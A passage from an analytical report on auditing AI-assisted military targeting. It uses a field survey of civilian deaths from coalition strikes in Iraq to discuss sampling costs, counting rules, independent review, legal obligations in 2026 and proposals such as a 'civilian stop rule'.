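| Coalition's own figures for Iraq | over 14,000 | 89 (0.6%) | 466 |

The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in one of every 157 strikes, while Khan and Gopal found them in one of every five, a rate 31 times as high. If staff had predicted before every strike that no civilians would die, they would have been right 99.4% of the time by the coalition's count and 80% of the time by Khan and Gopal's.

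The figure of 31 is uncertain, partly because it compares strikes in three populated areas with strikes in the whole country. If half of the 14,000 strikes had hit open country and killed no civilians, and the rest resembled the sample, the true rate would be 10%, or about 16 times the acknowledged one. The sample is also small, and even if the 30 strikes nearest to logged ones were a random sample, the 95% interval for their rate would run from 10% to 37%.

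The three areas also differed a lot, and because they were chosen by hand, they cannot represent the whole country. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes (33%) killed civilians. The share in the other two areas together must have been about 13%, and a single attack on an electrical substation in Aden caused at least 18 of the 32 deaths in those two areas.

Khan and Gopal think they probably underestimated the national rate. They left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians, and strikes after December 2016, when the coalition let more commanders on the ground call in aircraft. Gopal adds that a local tribe with long-standing ties to American forces gave the coalition better informants in this region than elsewhere. Families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so some of their dead children are probably missing from the count. But some residents may have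 concealed that a dead relative was a fighter, which is why searching the rubble mattered.

The coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, including the 21 within 50 metres of its own logged strikes. This result does not depend on any comparison with the rest of Iraq.

The survey also shows why strikes went wrong. An Islamic State target was nearby in about a third of the strikes that killed civilians, but Khan and Gopal could find none in about half. In one case, an informant had seen a mortar under some trees, but the fighters had moved it by the time aircraft attacked. Auditors of an AI tool need this information to separate misidentification from harm to bystanders.

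### What a random sample would cost

To audit an AI tool, investigators could randomly sample two groups of strikes from the log, one made with the tool and one without it, and examine them as Khan and Gopal did. If the true harm rate were 20%, a group of 100 strikes would give an estimate accurate to within about 8 percentage points, and a group of 400 to within about 4. A sample of 100 out of 1,000 strikes has only a 10% chance of including any particular rare disaster, such as the Mosul strike of March 2017, so auditors should investigate every known large incident and sample the rest.

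Khan and Gopal spent 18 months on their reporting and visited nearly 150 sites. Detecting a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 14% to 20%, like the change in Somalia, would take about 1,200 sites. At their pace, one pair of investigators would need 12 years to visit that many, and 12 pairs would need one year. Most newspapers could not afford this, but it would be a modest expense for a coalition that had carried out more than 27,500 strikes by late 2017.

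Access is the harder problem. The two reporters could work only after Iraqi forces had retaken each town, and the coalition said that problems with access and security kept it from routinely sending investigators. American auditors would find it almost impossible to interview residents in person in Iran or in parts of Somalia under al-Shabaab. They could use satellite images, telephone interviews and hospital records, but these may not show whether a dead man was a fighter.

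Auditors should keep strikes they cannot visit in the sample as unknowns, because these may well differ from the ones they can visit. If auditors draw 200 strikes and can visit only 120, of which 24 harmed civilians, the share of all 200 that harmed civilians could be anywhere from 12% to 52%, depending on how many of the other 80 did.

### The counting rule and the outside reviewer

Before they see any results, auditors should write down their counting rule, including what counts as one strike and how close a bomb site must be to a logged strike to match it. Otherwise, they could pick the distance that gives the total they prefer. In Khan and Gopal's survey, raising the maximum distance from 50 to 600 metres increased the number of deaths linked to the coalition from 21 to 54, but hardly changed the share of strikes that killed civilians.

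The reviewer should be independent because the people who carried out a strike may not know that they made a mistake. In July 2016, American special forces reported killing 85 fighters in three Islamic State "staging areas" near Tokhar, in northern Syria. In a later investigation, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Khan found that they had hit houses.

Mistakes can also go unreported after somebody has found them. In September 2015, the coalition bombed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, killing four members of the family, and published video of the strike, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Within six weeks, the coalition had internally assessed the report of civilian deaths as credible, but it left the deaths out of its public total for more than a year. A spokesman blamed "an administrative oversight". When Razzo asked the American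 embassy for help, a military lawyer replied that nobody could prove American involvement.

Armies have good reasons to keep outsiders away from targeting records, which can reveal informants and surveillance methods. Khan asked officers how they interpreted drone footage in places where Islamic State's rule kept many women indoors, so that a family home might seem to contain only men. The officers said they could not discuss in detail what they knew about the group's habits. A reviewer with a security clearance could have examined what they knew and published only totals.

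Officers also object that the enemy spreads false reports of civilian deaths. A random sample partly solves this problem, because the enemy cannot choose which strikes investigators will visit, though it could still intimidate witnesses. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required both the view from the air and interviews on the ground.

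### Rules on review and reporting in late 2026

No binding international rule requires an audit of this kind. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges people who plan attacks to "do everything feasible to verify" their targets, and Wolf thinks this duty probably binds all states as customary law. The article does not require them to log the software's output.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that only advises a commander. Even where a review takes place, it cannot show before first use how a tool will perform in the field. If an army approves a tool at one cut-off score and lowers that score during the war, as Israeli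 officers said happened with Lavender, the review no longer describes the tool in use.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that legal reviews of AI tools rest on too little information. Engineers can seldom prove mathematically how the software will behave, simulations cover only some of the situations it will meet, and its reasoning is often too opaque for anyone to trace a failure. The group wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states can ensure, among other things, that the systems are reliable and traceable. It objects to using the battlefield as a testing ground, but audits need strikes to examine. An army could get some of the evidence by running a tool alongside its ordinary planning, keeping the tool's recommendations from the staff, and later comparing them with the staff's plans.

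The United States came closest to building the necessary institutions. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm included directions to use AI to reduce risk, and its December 2023 instruction set common definitions and standards of proof. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work, then scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and shut the institutions down under Defence Secretary Hegseth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes an official who said the administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office for training and doctrine, but needed Congress to change the law first. Both accounts may be right, since the office could still exist in law with hardly any staff.

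In July 2026, Hudson reported that a defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports planning, develops targets or recommends attacks. This would close a gap for decision-support tools, but the bill does not require an independent audit or a pause after a disaster. Witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

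UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 of December 2025 led to informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the talks to call for common practices on testing, auditing and review after attacks. It considers existing declarations on responsible military AI too abstract for armies to act on.

### Whether AI gives staff more time or less

Supporters of military AI argue that it can find civilians whom staff would miss. Palantir has built a check that searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes, using the American no-strike list and any other data the user adds. Its engineers acknowledge that the list can be out of date, and want to add phone locations, social media and reports from aid groups. The check could have found the school in Minab only if the list or the added data had included it. Lauren Spink of the civilian-protection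 group CIVIC also thinks that AI could reduce casualties, for example by predicting damage to water or power supplies more accurately.

Caution can also do harm. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked Air & Space Forces Magazine. But Crootof cites research on special operations in which missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

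The disagreement is largely about what armies do with the time that software saves. If it reduces an hour's search to a minute, staff can spend the other 59 minutes checking the target or finding 59 more. Spink sees a tension between speed and a thorough assessment of who is nearby. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses to work faster cannot blame a lack of time for skipping checks. Auditors could tell which choice an army had made from a log of the minutes spent on each target.

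Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave harm would suspend a tool in similar missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and the approval process. Software companies use a comparable rule when a service fails too often. The rule's effect would depend heavily on who decides what evidence is credible. If only the coalition's own acknowledgements had counted, none of the 75 deaths that Khan and Gopal documented would have triggered a suspension.
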